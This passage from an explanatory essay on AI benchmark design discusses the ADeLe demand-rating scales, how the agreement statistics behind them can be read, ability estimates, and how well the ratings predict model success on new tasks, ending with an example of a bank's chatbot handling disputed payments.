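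A hand-made taxonomy might also separate agent tasks from vision and mathematics, but the split on this component may reflect what one company chose to work on rather than a natural division between abilities. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. If Anthropic began to invest heavily in mathematics, the grouping could disappear without any change to the benchmarks.

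The general component is open to the same doubt. Epoch AI suggests two explanations for it. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same scores, but only the deep explanation gives a reason to expect good results on a new and unusual task that no developer had trained for.

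### Rating each question

Labels and correlations both treat a benchmark as one unit, even if its questions differ widely. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates individual questions on 18 scales of demand. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday facts. The last two are volume (how long a competent person would need) and atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere). A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess.

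Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could answer a question one level higher. A puzzle about which As are Bs, for example, might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and at level 0 for modelling other minds.

GPT-4o rated each question on one scale at a time. It received a description of each level with three examples, reasoned about the question in writing, and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. The resulting collection, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and 289,944 ratings.

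The ratings show what a benchmark demands besides the skill it is described as testing. For example, a Chinese civil service examination presented as a test of logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales. The ratings also show that several benchmarks on reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty. These demand ratings are a more detailed version of the 2022 facet of specificity, on which human raters often disagreed. The distribution of demands shows how much of each other skill a benchmark's questions need, so a rater no longer has to choose between "specific" and "contaminated" for the whole benchmark.

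### How well do people and models agree?

Five of the paper's authors checked the ratings on a sample of 900 questions, 50 for each scale, with three people per question. They first rated the questions independently, then discussed every question whose lowest and highest ratings differed by at least two levels, and settled the rest by majority vote. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the people before the discussion and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the final human ratings.

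These high figures are not chance-corrected in the same way as kappa. They use an index called *r*WG, which is 1 − *s*²/σ², where *s*² is the variance of the ratings that one question receives and σ² is the variance if raters chose all levels equally often. With six levels, σ² is about 2.92. If GPT-4o always differed from the human rating by exactly one level, *s*² would be 0.5 and the index would still be 0.83. If two raters tossed a coin to choose between levels 2 and 3 for every question, the index would average 0.91.

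The sample included at least three questions from each level, so the raters probably did much better than coin tosses. Krippendorff's alpha could show how much better, but the index can't. One passage in the preprint's main text calls the 0.86 a Spearman correlation, which would be stronger evidence that GPT-4o ordered the questions correctly, but the detailed table and another passage identify it as *r*WG.

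In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report tests with other models as raters. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.83 and the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 0.74. Because high values on this index are easy to reach, a fall to 0.74 is a substantial loss.

### From demands to abilities

Zhou and colleagues rate models on the same scales. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they select the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

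Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. Like the size limit in Burden's maze example, this figure shouldn't depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. The model's percentage score does, and adding enough level-5 questions would cut it from 62 to below 40. Adding other models to the study also wouldn't change the ability, though it could change a model's position on a factor.

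The estimates are less certain for the best models in the study, which date from late 2024. These models still answered many level-5 questions correctly, so their estimated abilities depend on extending the curve beyond the data. Models have improved a great deal since, and the collection probably has too few hard questions to measure those of late 2026.

### Predicting success on new questions

Burden argues that evaluation is about prediction, since calling a system fit for a purpose implies that it will perform well later. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training a separate predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor received the 18 demand ratings and the figure for guessing, and estimated whether its model would answer a question correctly.

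They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| What was new to the predictor | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the questions | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | much lower than for new tasks |

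On familiar material, the demand ratings predict little better than a language model trained on the text of the questions. They are more useful on unfamiliar material, which matters more to someone deciding whether to use a model for a new job. An AUROC of 0.75 still means that, given one success and one failure, the predictor ranks them in the wrong order a quarter of the time.

GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, both with its own ratings of the questions and when Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3's ratings instead. Its ranking therefore does not come from having rated its own test.

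### Do these particular scales matter?

Zhou and colleagues also compared their scales with two other taxonomies. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use, has six levels of learning goals, from knowledge to evaluation. Miller and Tang's scheme has six kinds of task, such as summarising and finding information. For this comparison, the researchers used a formula instead of a trained predictor. It first turns the gap between an ability *a* and a demand *d* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*))). The probability is 0.88 when the ability is two levels above the demand and 0.12 when it is two levels below.

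The formula then combines the probabilities from all the scales, giving extra weight to the lowest ones. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 combine to about 0.35, which is below their average of 0.5. This makes sense because a model that can do the arithmetic but can't understand the question will usually fail. The best version of the formula reached an AUROC of 0.76 with the ADeLe scales, 0.70 with Bloom's taxonomy and 0.67 with Miller and Tang's.

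A taxonomy's categories therefore affect how well it predicts results. The comparison doesn't show that the 18 scales divide abilities correctly, because they also provide more information about each question than the other two schemes do. When the researchers merged the scales into eleven broader dimensions, the trained predictor did almost as well, with 0.83, 0.80 and 0.75 in the three tests. Several of the narrower distinctions thus add little to prediction, although they may still help explain why a model failed.

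### Choosing between labels, score patterns and demands

The bank from the earlier examples might want to know whether its chatbot could start handling disputed payments. Before anyone had run a model, the bank could use labels to search for tests with realistic conversations, conflicting interests and several people who must approve a refund. But it couldn't tell from a suitable label whether the chatbot would pass.

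Score patterns would help the bank avoid paying for unnecessary tests. If two customer-service benchmarks ranked current models almost identically, it could run the cheaper one. It would need results from many models to know this, and the correlation wouldn't show that either test was relevant to disputed payments.

The bank could use demand ratings to predict whether a chatbot would succeed on each dispute. A chatbot with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning but only 2 in identifying relevant information would probably fail on a dispute that required level 4 in both. The bank would have to be careful, however, because Zhou and colleagues included only written questions with objective answers, and a dispute may take several conversations. Their scales also measure only what a model can do, so they couldn't show whether a capable chatbot would tend to give in to a persuasive fraudster. *Capabilities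 Ain't All You Need* (2026) is about such tendencies. None of the 18 scales records who may authorise a refund, so two disputes could have identical demands even if the chatbot could settle one by itself and needed a manager's approval for the other.
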